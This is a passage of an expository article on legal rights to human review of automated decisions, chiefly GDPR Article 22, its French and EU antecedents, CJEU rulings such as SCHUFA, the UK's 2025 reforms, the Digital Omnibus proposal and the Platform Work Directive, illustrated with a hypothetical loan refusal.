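# Rights to human review of automated decisions: individual correction and system change

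## What a right to human review is and how it arose

A right to human review lets a person whom an automated system has refused, blocked or penalised ask for a human being to look at the decision again, with power to change it. The best-known version stands in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's 2016 law on the use of personal data, but the idea is older: France legislated against judgement by computer profile in 1978. The worry behind such laws is widespread. In the UK, 91% of adults are concerned that computers will make important decisions about them without human input, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment. (The ICO, or Information Commissioner's Office, was the UK's data protection regulator until September 2026.)

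In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a woman returns home after nine years working abroad and applies to a bank for a loan. She has a steady salary and has repaid all her overseas debts. The bank's scoring system uses only domestic credit records, finds eight months of them, and refuses her within seconds, without any employee seeing her file. She uses her right to human review and sends in her foreign bank statements. A loan officer reads them, concludes she is a good risk, and grants the loan.

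In law, the bank is the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data and that owes the duties under the GDPR. Its refusal is a *solely automated decision*, meaning a decision about a person taken without meaningful human involvement. The officer's second look is *human review*, which the GDPR calls "human intervention". The applicant also *contests* the refusal when she argues that it was wrong and seeks a different answer. The GDPR lists human intervention and contesting as separate entitlements, alongside a third, the right to express one's point of view. In practice, according to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making, people may exercise all three at once when they challenge a decision. The same guidance uses a loan to illustrate what a person needs to know before she can challenge a decision: which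 data the system used, what period they covered, what it decided and which risk factors it identified. The period is crucial for the returning applicant, because unless the bank tells her that it looked at eight months of records, she has no reason to send the other nine years.

The officer might approve the loan and close the file, while the scoring system goes on refusing applicants like her. This is an *individual correction*, which changes the outcome for one person and leaves the system as it was. Alternatively, the officer's note might reach the team that maintains the scoring system, and the bank might begin to accept foreign credit records or send returning residents to a human from the start. This is a *system change*, which means changing the rule, model, data or threshold, or withdrawing the system, so that later cases come out differently.

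Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 applicants in a month, including 40 creditworthy people who have just returned from abroad. Twenty of the 1,000 ask for a review, including three of the returning residents. Ten of the 20 succeed, including all three returning residents. The *appeal rate*, the share of adverse decisions that people challenge, is 2%. The *reversal rate*, the share of challenged decisions that the bank changes in the person's favour, is 50%. If the bank stops at individual correction, three of the 40 get their loans and next month's 40 face the same rule. If it changes the system, next month's 40 are assessed fairly without having to ask for a review. This month's other 37 still gain nothing unless the bank also reopens old files, a separate step that is easy to overlook.

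### Four reasons for a reversal

A reviewer may reverse a decision for at least four quite different reasons, and what the bank can learn about the scoring system depends on the reason.

The simplest reason for a reversal is *wrong or missing data*. The file may contain a default that belongs to someone with the same name, or lack an account that the system would have counted. For such cases, the ICO tells organisations to let people supply information that the organisation missed. A reversal of this kind suggests a problem with the bank's records or suppliers, and gives no reason to change the scoring rule. The problem may still affect other people. A clerk's typing error harms one applicant, but a credit bureau that confuses people with the same name harms many, and the bank cannot tell from a single file which kind of error it has found.

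Another of the four reasons is a *misapplied rule*, where the data and the policy are right but the program doesn't follow the policy. For example, the bank's written policy might count accounts that a customer held before moving abroad, while the software skips any that have since closed. Of the four reasons, this one gives the clearest signal that the system needs repair, because the software makes the same mistake for every applicant with a closed account. The bank can also fix it without debating its lending policy.

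The applicant in the story is neither of these. Every figure in her file was accurate, and the system did what the bank built it to do. She is a *misfit case*, in which a rule is applied correctly but gives a wrong result because it leaves out something that matters. A short domestic record usually means little experience of repaying debt, but hers was short because she had lived elsewhere. The system had no way to take into account the fact that would have changed its decision. Misfits can be hard to distinguish from cases of missing data. If the system had been able to use foreign records and the bank had simply failed to fetch hers, the fault would have been in the data.

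When a bank's rule doesn't fit an applicant, the rule may be too crude, or the case may show only that all rules are crude somewhere. Collecting and checking foreign credit records costs money, so if returning residents are few, a bank might sensibly keep the rule and leave the exceptions to its loan officers. Human review then corrects individual decisions while the rule stays in place. This arrangement depends on the affected applicants coming forward, and some don't know that the rule has misjudged them. In *Minding the machine*, the legal scholar Lee Bygrave (2000) imagined a bank's program that offers a customer a loan while ignoring details of her life that would have earned her a larger one on better terms. She may well be content with the offer and never appeal.

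The last reason is *leniency*. The officer may grant the loan out of sympathy, to keep a customer or to end a complaint, even though the score was a fair estimate of the risk. The bank can learn a good deal about its reviewers from this reversal, but almost nothing about its scoring. If it mistook the leniency for evidence of a scoring error and loosened its threshold, it would lend more freely to everyone because one officer had been lenient.

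The four look identical in a count of outcomes. The ten reversals in the example could be ten cases that did not fit the system, ten clerical errors or ten lenient decisions by the reviewer. The ICO asks organisations to record how the human reviewed each decision, and to treat regular reversals as a possible sign of a problem in the system. A count can raise that suspicion, but finding the fault requires knowing the reasons for the reversals.

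### Human involvement before a decision, human review after it

Human review takes place after a decision, whereas *human involvement* is a person's part in making it. If that involvement is meaningful, the decision is not solely automated, so the special rules, including the right to human review, do not apply. The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 warns organisations against confusing the two.

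The formal test for human involvement is strict. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person must assess the decision before it takes effect, while it can still be changed, and must have the training to understand the system and the authority to depart from its output. Designing the system does not count, because that happens long before any individual case, and neither does entering the data. Spot checks are also insufficient because they miss some decisions. In one ICO example that meets the test, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager studies the data before deciding whether to issue a warning. In an example that does not, a bank's system sets customers' credit limits by profiling them, and a human looks at an individual case only if the customer challenges the result. The bank's decisions are still automated because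 the possibility of a later challenge does not count as human involvement.

Human review starts where that second example ends, after the decision has been made. It happens case by case, at the affected person's request. The ICO expects the reviewer to have much the same qualities as before (training, discretion and authority to change the outcome). The reviewer must also consider both the data the system used and any new evidence the person brings. In the loan example, the foreign bank statements enter the process only at this stage. A conscientious officer who checked every refusal beforehand, using the same eight months of records as the machine, might also have refused the applicant.

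Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, describe the same division as one between a human "in the loop" and a human "on request". They draw on two examples that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in 2020. In these examples, only a human may reject an application for social security benefits, whereas an AI system may reject a credit card application as long as human review is possible afterwards. The second arrangement is much cheaper for the organisation, which pays for human review only when an applicant asks for it. It also shifts the burden to the applicant, who has to know that she can ask and then do so.

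The distinction also affects the statistics. In 2024, 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data reported automated decision-making, as did 10% of large ones. The ICO's impact assessment attributes these low figures partly to the many organisations that describe their systems as "decision support" because a human takes part. The extent of that human involvement is uncertain. Among organisations that had adopted AI, 67% reported significant checking of its outputs, but these are the organisations' own assessments.

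The UK's version of Article 22 generally banned solely automated decisions, with exceptions. On 5 February 2026, the UK replaced it with provisions that mostly permit such decisions if safeguards are in place, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Human review is one of those safeguards, so it now provides some of the protection that the ban once did. The British guidance interpreting the new law is unfinished. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) that the Commission had taken over on 30 September. In November, the Commission's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

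### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

All these provisions descend from a French law of January 1978. Its final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), opens by declaring that computing must serve every citizen. Article 2 forbids courts to base any decision that appraises human conduct on an automated profile of the person. Public authorities and private bodies may use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for their decision. Article 3 gives everyone the right to know and contest the data and reasoning used in automated processing when its results are used against them.

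Neither article mentions a human reviewer, and Article 3 does not specify what should happen to the reasoning once a person has successfully contested it. The French legislators set stricter rules for data. A person could demand the correction of an inaccurate or incomplete record, and in a dispute the organisation that held it generally bore the burden of proof. Article 37 also required the keeper of a file to correct it without being asked on learning that it was wrong. That duty is nearly half a century old, but it covered errors in a person's record, not in the rule that the computer applied to it.

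Few countries followed, and Bygrave counts less than a handful with comparable provisions before 1995, including Portugal and Spain. In 1995 the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive, which member states had to write into their own law. The French government said in a bill before the Assemblée nationale that France had largely helped to inspire the Directive. Article 15 gave every person the right not to be subject to a decision that had legal or otherwise significant effects and rested solely on automated processing intended to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work.

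Bygrave collects the drafters' reasons for the right. In 1990 the European Commission wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and feared that institutions would come to judge them by their "data shadow" alone. By 1992 it also worried that a computer's result would look so objective that a human decision-maker might give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. This is an early description of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. The same worry applies to human review, since a loan officer who reviews a refusal usually knows what the machine concluded.

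In its 1992 commentary, the Commission considered a case close to the returning applicant's. It accepted that a bank might approve loans on an automatic score alone. If the score was negative, however, the bank had to protect the applicant's interests, for example by delaying its final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. Under that approach, a person would review the case before the refusal became final, without the applicant having to ask. The Directive as adopted was less strict. It allowed solely automated decisions in connection with contracts, or where a law authorised them, subject to "suitable measures". The only measure it named for contracts was an arrangement for the person to put their point of view.

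Article 15 achieved little. Bygrave compared it to a house of cards because the right applied only if several conditions were all met. For example, it did not apply when a cash machine refused money to a customer because her account was empty, since the machine had not evaluated her character, though it did apply to a refusal based on automated analysis of her payment history. States could also choose how to implement the article. Belgium prohibited such decisions, while Norway gave people a right they had to invoke, so a decision stood unless someone objected. Lazcoz and de Hert describe the article as rarely enforced, poorly understood and easily circumvented, and report that by early 2022 neither it nor its successor had been central to any case before the EU's Court of Justice.

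Bygrave also concluded that a successful objection would require a controller to critically review the criteria behind the decision, but not to change them or add others, though the review might well lead it to do so. In the loan example, the bank would have had to reconsider its reliance on domestic records but could then have continued to rely on them.

The GDPR, which replaced the Directive in 2018, kept the basic design and strengthened the safeguards. When Article 22 permits a solely automated decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the controller must offer at least human intervention, a chance to express a point of view and a way to contest the decision. Mendoza and Bygrave, in *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, judge that Article 22 on its face protects people better than its predecessor. Lazcoz and de Hert, however, argue that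 Article 22, like its predecessor, became an unenforceable "second-class right".

### The central question and the evidence for it

Legislation from the French law onwards has set out what an individual may demand more clearly than what happens to the system afterwards. Does human review mainly help individuals whom a general rule treats wrongly, or does it also change the system that produced the decision?

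Several kinds of evidence bear on this, and each has limits. Legal texts establish what the bank owes the applicant and whether it must revise its scoring once she has won, but not whether any bank complies. Theoretical arguments can explain why a rule will always fit some cases badly and why a human might notice them, but observation is needed to find out how often humans do. Proposals for *contestability by design*, which means building a system and its surrounding process so that people can effectively challenge its decisions, describe how an officer's reasons might reach the scoring team, without showing that they will. Experiments can measure whether reviewers catch a wrong score or simply defer to it, though the participants are usually volunteers with less at stake than a loan officer or a borrower.

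Records from outside the laboratory have the opposite weakness. Regulators and courts examine real systems and can order changes to them, but they mostly see disputes that someone was determined enough to bring. Appeal statistics cover far more people, but a 50% reversal rate among the 20 applicants who challenged the bank is little evidence about the 980 who did not, and no evidence of whether the bank changed its rule. Case histories can follow a complaint from one person's letter to the withdrawal of a system, but they cover the cases that became famous. They would miss a bank that quietly fixed its scoring after three appeals.

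## When Article 22 of the GDPR applies and what it gives a person

Paragraph 1 of Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for her or "similarly significantly affects" her. Under paragraph 2, this right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, if a law authorises it, or if she has given explicit consent. Paragraph 3 sets out the safeguards a controller must provide when it relies on a contract or consent. Paragraph 4 restricts decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or religious belief.

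The order matters, because a case that fails an early test, such as one that a loan officer really decided, never reaches the safeguards.

### Decisions with serious effects

The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71, which guides interpretation of the articles but is not binding, gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention. The ICO's guidance on the equivalent UK rule is more helpful on what does not count as a decision. It says that a business that accepts only certain payment cards made its decision when it chose the cards, and its payment system merely applies that choice. By contrast, a lettings platform makes a decision when it analyses someone's letting history, payment behaviour and ratings from past landlords, and then blocks them from renting an expensive property.

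The line is less firm than these examples suggest. A bank could replace its scoring model with one rule that refuses anyone with less than twelve months of domestic records. The returning applicant would get the same refusal in the same few seconds, but the bank could now argue that a human had decided everything in advance and that no automated evaluation had taken place. That argument should fail, because a credit refusal is a judgement about a person's reliability, however crude the rule behind it. If it succeeded, the crudest rules, which are likely to produce the most misfit cases, would fall outside Article 22.

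The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect. A decision has a legal effect when it changes someone's legal status or rights, as when an authority refuses a visa or issues a fine. The ICO's examples of similarly significant effects involve credit, work, housing, education and health care, while a video service's recommendations would usually fall short. The same decision can significantly affect one person but not another. If an organisation cannot reliably tell who will be significantly affected, it should, in the ICO's view, apply the safeguards to everyone.

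### Scores that other organisations rely on

Lenders often buy scores from a credit agency, and each company can then say the other made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) addressed this problem on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, its first ruling on the scope of Article 22. The case is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency whose scoring was in dispute.

SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay by assigning them to groups with similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as those groups did. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made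 the actual decisions. When the data protection commissioner of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more, OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself a solely automated decision.

The CJEU held that a decision can include a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that the scoring was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics, and the Court accepted that it met the "solely automated" condition. To assess the score's effects, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. They concluded that an agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender "draws strongly".

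A narrower reading would have left a gap in legal protection. The agency would not have had to explain its reasoning to OQ, because it would not have counted as having made a decision. The lender generally could not have explained the score, because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

The ruling also affects where human review takes place. Article 22 requires human intervention "on the part of the controller", and the agency is the controller for the score. The agency's reviewer can correct the score, which a loan officer cannot do, but only the loan officer can grant the loan. OQ might well prefer review by the loan officer. Review at the agency could do more for everyone else, because a better scoring method would affect the customers of every lender that buys the scores. However, paragraph 3 does not require the agency to look beyond the individual's file.

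### When a human takes only a nominal part

Lawyers have long worried about the word "solely" in Article 22, according to *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary from Cloisters, a set of London barristers. A bank might have an employee confirm each of its scoring system's refusals with a click. If the click counts as human involvement, Article 22 does not apply, and the applicant has no right to human review even though no person really decided her case. She would have had that right if the refusal had been openly automated.

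SCHUFA makes this manoeuvre riskier. *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* (Law360) takes the judgment to cover banks whose staff take part in lending decisions but follow the score in almost all of them. However, the protection depends on evidence. A post on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023), published a week after the ruling, pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about lenders' behaviour. A court would have to make that finding afresh in another case.

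If the bank's officers review 1,000 refusals recommended by the system and overturn five, they have followed it 99.5% of the time, which is clearly "almost all". If they overturn 150, they have followed it 85% of the time, and the judgment sets no percentage for deciding whether that is enough. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the officers are approving refusals without checking them, since careful officers working with a good score would also agree with it most of the time. To decide whether the officers were really reviewing the refusals, a court would need to know how long they spent on each file, what they could see and whether they had real authority to disagree, which the bank knows but the applicant does not.

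SCHUFA also concerned a score that one company passed to another. If a bank both calculates the score and decides on the loan, a court could extend the reasoning, because the score has the same influence. But the bank would hold all the relevant information itself, so the CJEU's concern about a gap in legal protection between two companies would not arise.

### The three exceptions

Once a decision passes the tests in paragraph 1, the controller needs an exception. For a loan, the obvious one is necessity for a contract, and its scope depends largely on what "necessary" means. Loan officers assessed applications by hand long before computers did, so the exception would almost never apply if automation were necessary only when no human could do the job. It would cover almost every commercial use if being quicker or cheaper were enough. The Commission's 2025 proposal addresses this ambiguity.

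The second route is a law that authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. Recital 71 mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as examples. In SCHUFA, the CJEU held that such a law must give people at least the three rights in paragraph 3, including human intervention, even though that paragraph refers only to contracts and consent. The law must also oblige the controller to use appropriate statistical procedures, minimise the risk of errors, correct inaccuracies and prevent discriminatory effects. These further duties concern the method of scoring, so they could benefit people who never complain. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the German statute on credit scoring qualified, because it regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

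Explicit consent, the remaining exception, protects people least when they have little choice but to give it, as when every lender in a market asks for it. Whichever exception applies, paragraph 4 bars decisions based on sensitive data unless the person has explicitly consented to the use of those data or a law permits their use for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require safeguards.

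### A prohibition, or a right that someone has to invoke

Lawyers have disagreed about what happens when no exception applies. Some read Article 22 as a right that a person has to invoke, the approach Norway took under the earlier Directive. A bank could then automate its refusals until somebody objected. Others read it as a prohibition, so the bank would need an exception before refusing its first applicant, and a regulator could intervene without waiting for a complaint. In the example of 1,000 refusals and 20 requests for review, a prohibition would cover all 1,000 applicants, while a right that has to be invoked would protect at most the 20 who asked for review.

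The wording favours interpreting Article 22 as a right that a person must invoke, rather than as a prohibition. Paragraph 1 speaks of a "right", and Article 23 of the GDPR refers to the "obligations and rights" in Articles 12 to 22 as a group. A practical argument for this interpretation is that many people would rather have an instant answer than wait for an official, and a prohibition would restrict a service they do not object to.

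One reason to read Article 22 as a prohibition, rather than a right that a person must invoke, is that people who don't know a decision about them was automated cannot object to it. The article's structure also points towards a prohibition. When a decision falls under the contract or consent exception, paragraph 3 already lets the person ask for a human. If invoking the right only brought a human into the case, the exceptions would change very little. They make more sense if a stricter rule applies outside them.

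The CJEU adopted the stricter interpretation in SCHUFA, calling paragraph 1 "a prohibition in principle" whose infringement a person does not need to invoke individually. For practical purposes, that settles the question in the EU. A controller must therefore justify an automated practice as a whole before using it on anyone, and the safeguards then apply case by case.

### What the three safeguards add to one another

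Paragraph 3 gives the applicant three safeguards. The first is *human intervention* by the controller, here the bank, which may use one of its own employees because the paragraph doesn't require an independent reviewer. The right to *express a point of view* lets the applicant submit her foreign bank statements, which makes it the most useful of the three in a misfit case. The right to *contest* the decision goes further than a chance to be heard, because it lets her dispute the outcome.

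The paragraph sets no standard for judging whether a challenge should succeed. This matters little when the bank has used someone else's default or its software has departed from its policy, because the reviewer can check the decision against the facts or the rule. The bank's refusal of the returning applicant was correct by both measures. To find in her favour, the officer has to make an exception to the rule, and Article 22 gives him no guidance on when to do so. A bank could consider her challenge, confirm that it had applied the rule properly and uphold its refusal.

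### The explanation a controller owes

People can't easily contest a decision if they don't know how it was made. Recital 71 mentions a right to an explanation, but Article 22 does not. The CJEU found the right in Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Court assumed that this was an automated decision under Article 22 and did not discuss whether losing such a small contract was significant. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency pleaded trade secrecy in court and lost in October 2019. It had told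 CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, nevertheless considered that the agency had done enough, so CK went to court again.

An expert appointed by the second court said CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the agency should also supply a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

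In February 2025 the CJEU confirmed "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles actually applied. The judges held that the main purpose of this right is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3). Giving someone a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is therefore not enough, because an ordinary person could not readily understand it. She must be able to tell which of her data the controller used and how. The controller must explain the system even if it is complex. Telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result might satisfy the test. If the agency's actual profile of CK differed from the one it had shown her, it would also have to explain the difference.

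The Court ruled that a company that considers information a protected trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake, according to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

An explanation based on changed data would serve the returning applicant well. If the bank told her that three years of domestic records would have been enough, she would see at once that her years abroad had not counted. The method is weaker when the system has no input for the missing fact. A man whose income fell because he spent a year caring for a parent might learn that €400 more a month would have got him the loan, but he would still have to work out that the system had no way to take into account why his income fell. The expert's longer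 list would have been more useful to someone testing whether the agency treated everyone consistently, because a short, clear explanation that helps a person dispute her own result may reveal little about anybody else's.

The case also gives an idea of the effort involved. More than five years after an Austrian court ruled in her favour, CK was still litigating over what the agency had to tell her, a step that comes before contesting the refusal itself.

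### The UK keeps the safeguards and drops the general prohibition

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. A British bank no longer needs to show that automating a loan decision is necessary for a contract or falls under another of the old exceptions.

Article 22B retains two restrictions. Automated decisions that use sensitive data require explicit consent, or a substantial public interest combined with either a contract or a law. Organisations also cannot base automated decisions on a "recognised legitimate interest", which is one of a set of pre-approved public-interest purposes for which they need not weigh the effect on the individual.

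The safeguards in Article 22C are at least as broad as the European ones. The controller must inform the person about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. These duties apply to every significant solely automated decision based on personal data, whatever the legal ground. The returning applicant therefore loses little protection after the bank refuses her, but the bank no longer has to justify its earlier choice to automate that kind of decision.

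Article 22A also expressly addresses nominal human involvement. Anyone judging whether a person's involvement was "meaningful" must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. According to the ICO, this is because profiling is often too complex for a human reviewer to explain or challenge fully. However, Article 22D lets a minister make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that define whether human involvement is meaningful in particular kinds of case. Such regulations could rule out quick confirmations by click or accept them.

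The same Act sets different rules for the police and the intelligence services. A police force may withhold the safeguards where, for example, they would prejudice an investigation. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The suspect therefore gets a human review without asking for it, and perhaps without knowing about it. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore fall outside the rule if an officer could have intervened, even if the officer never opened the file.

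### The Commission's proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. The Commission wanted to clarify in Article 22 that controllers may take solely automated decisions when the specified conditions are met, and that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

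AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on automated decisions and make them easier. In principle, a rule that forbids such decisions except in three situations covers the same cases as one that permits them only in those three. The wording could still matter in doubtful cases, since courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

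The clarification about contracts would have a more direct effect. Its supporters can fairly argue that a bank could never prove that humans were incapable of assessing a loan, so a strict test would close the exception to ordinary credit. A strict test might also encourage lenders to add an employee who only clicks to approve the automated decision. Opponents can answer that if the availability of a human never counts against automation, it is hard to see which commercial decisions the word "necessary" would exclude. The drafters also wrote that a controller with several equally effective automated solutions should use the least intrusive one, but this compares only automated solutions.

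The proposal then went to the Council of the EU, where member state governments negotiate. In March 2026, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed a first Council draft that no longer weakened Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, still wanted the whole package rejected, arguing that simplification should mean better enforcement and clearer obligations.

The disappearance was only partial. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a Presidency note of 17 April, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition with its limited exemptions. It also describes an accompanying recital 38, under which a contract can justify an automated decision even if the decision could also be made without automation. The Council's revised draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), takes the same approach.

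Advocates of reform were unhappy too. In June, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, argued that what remained of the GDPR reforms had largely moved into recitals and regulators' guidance, which lack the force of an article. That is formally correct, but the post may underestimate the influence of recitals. The CJEU relied on recital 71 in SCHUFA to decide which safeguards an authorising law must contain, and again in Dun & Bradstreet Austria when it recognised the right to an explanation. A recital on the meaning of "necessary" could carry similar weight in the next dispute over a bank's scoring.

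The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's report, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers the position's treatment of personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22. The European Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's German news report *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and negotiations can begin only after that. Until the institutions agree on a text and it takes effect, Article 22 keeps its 2016 wording, and a bank in the EU still needs one of the three exceptions before its system refuses anyone.

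## Which laws require a review to change the system as well as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR requires the bank to give the returning applicant a new decision if she wins her review, but it does not require the bank to examine the scoring rule, count how often its officers overturn refusals or report anything to a regulator. Paragraph 3 requires "suitable measures" and lists the three rights as a minimum, so a court might find that suitable measures sometimes include more. Other parts of the GDPR concern the system directly, such as the duty to keep personal data accurate and the regulators' power to order changes to a controller's processing. These apply whether or not anyone has asked for a review, and winning one does not trigger them.

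Several other sets of rules address more than the individual case. The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*) covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and taxi drivers. Its Digital Services Act of 2022 covers online platforms' decisions about posts and accounts, and its AI Act of 2024 covers AI in sensitive uses, including credit scoring and recruitment. Canada has had a directive on automated decisions by federal departments since 2019. In the United States, Colorado and California passed laws in 2026.

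| Rules | Right granted | Who reviews | Deadline | Duty to report, monitor or alter the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention, expressing a view, contesting | A person acting for the controller | One month, extendable by two | None in the article |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | The same, plus information about the decision | A person acting for the controller | One month, extendable by two | None in the article; draft advice to monitor reversals |
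| Platform Work Directive | Explanation and review | The platform | Written reply within two weeks | Prevent repeats of decisions that infringe rights; evaluate the effects of decisions every two years |
| Digital Services Act | Complaint to the platform, then to an outside body | Qualified staff supervise; then a certified body | None fixed for the platform; 90 days for the outside body, or up to 180 | Publish complaints, reversals and error indicators; the largest platforms must also reduce systemic risks |
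| AI Act | Explanation only | Nobody | None fixed | Monitor high-risk systems and correct those that break the Act's rules |
| Canada's directive | Whatever appeal route the programme already has | Depends on the programme | Depends on the programme | Monitor outcomes on a schedule; publish results |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Correction of data, human review | A trained person with authority to override | Notice of the system's role within 30 days | Keep records for three years |
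| California, SB 947 | Notice after the decision | A person who must corroborate the output | Before the employer acts | Do not use an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate |

### Platform workers

Of these, only the Platform Work Directive makes a wrong decision about one person a legal reason to change the system. It also covers more decisions than Article 22 because its rules apply to any significant decision that an automated system takes or supports. A platform therefore cannot avoid them by having an employee confirm the software's recommendation. A platform that suspends a courier's account must give her written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect and provide a contact person with the training and authority to discuss them. She or her representative can then ask for a review, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. Article 11 is headed "Human review",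 but its paragraph on reviews places the duty on the platform and does not describe the reviewer.

If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it, or pay adequate compensation if correction is impossible. "In any event", it must also take the steps necessary to avoid such decisions in the future, including, "if appropriate", modifying the automated system or ceasing to use it. Compensating her therefore does not fully discharge the platform's duty. The platform may, however, retrain its staff or rewrite their instructions instead of changing the system, where that would be enough to avoid such decisions.

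The condition about rights narrows the duty considerably. Suppose an app offers less work to couriers who often arrive late, and one courier is late because a lifting bridge cuts her district in two. An employee reviews her case and restores her hours. If her contract allows the app to rank couriers by punctuality, the ranking was harsh but probably lawful, and Article 11 doesn't oblige the platform to change it to account for the bridge. If she is late because of a disability, the ranking may be unlawful discrimination, in which case the platform would have to stop it happening again. So when a rule suits someone's circumstances badly, the platform has to change the system only if the rule also breached somebody's rights. Article 11 would more easily cover a case where her file contained someone else's data or the software departed from her contract.

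Even after a clear infringement, a platform may not have to change its scoring. Article 10 requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. If the app's software suspended the courier by itself, the platform broke that rule. But it could prevent a repetition by having an employee make such decisions after looking at the same punctuality score.

The deadline for correcting a decision can also pass before the platform has to answer a request for review. The platform must answer a request within two weeks of receiving it, but must correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of making it. A courier who loses her account on 1 March and asks for a review on 10 March may have to wait until 24 March for a reply, nine days after the deadline for correcting the decision.

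Article 10 can also lead to system change without a complaint. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate, with the involvement of workers' representatives, how individual automated decisions affect the people who work through it. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or that decisions have infringed rights, the platform has the same duty to prevent further cases. This may help couriers who never challenge a decision more than the right to a review does. The staff who carry out the evaluation must have authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for using it, a protection that Article 22 of the GDPR does not give a bank's loan officer.

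When the directive was still a draft, Clifford, Goldenfein and colleagues argued in *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making* that Article 22 was an early form of a right to "social dialogue", meaning a say for people in how automated systems govern their working lives. On its face, Article 22 gives that say to one person at a time. The directive adds a collective element, because representatives can request reviews on a worker's behalf and receive the results of the evaluations, and platforms must consult them on substantial changes to the systems. A union that sees forty couriers complain about the same bridge is better placed to ask for a new rule than any one of them.

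Data protection authorities enforce these articles where personal data are concerned, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, which is the GDPR's higher ceiling. But a courier generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company until the member state has written it into national law. The deadline for doing so was 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), which draws on a survey by the news site EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive. On the eve of the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported that about half of the states without a law were debating one and that France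 was still drafting one. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and most of them cannot yet use the right.

### Publishing reversals under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act relies on publicity instead. When an online platform removes a post or suspends an account, the user has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds for thinking the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and the platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means. This guarantee is limited, because software can still sort the complaints and propose the answers.

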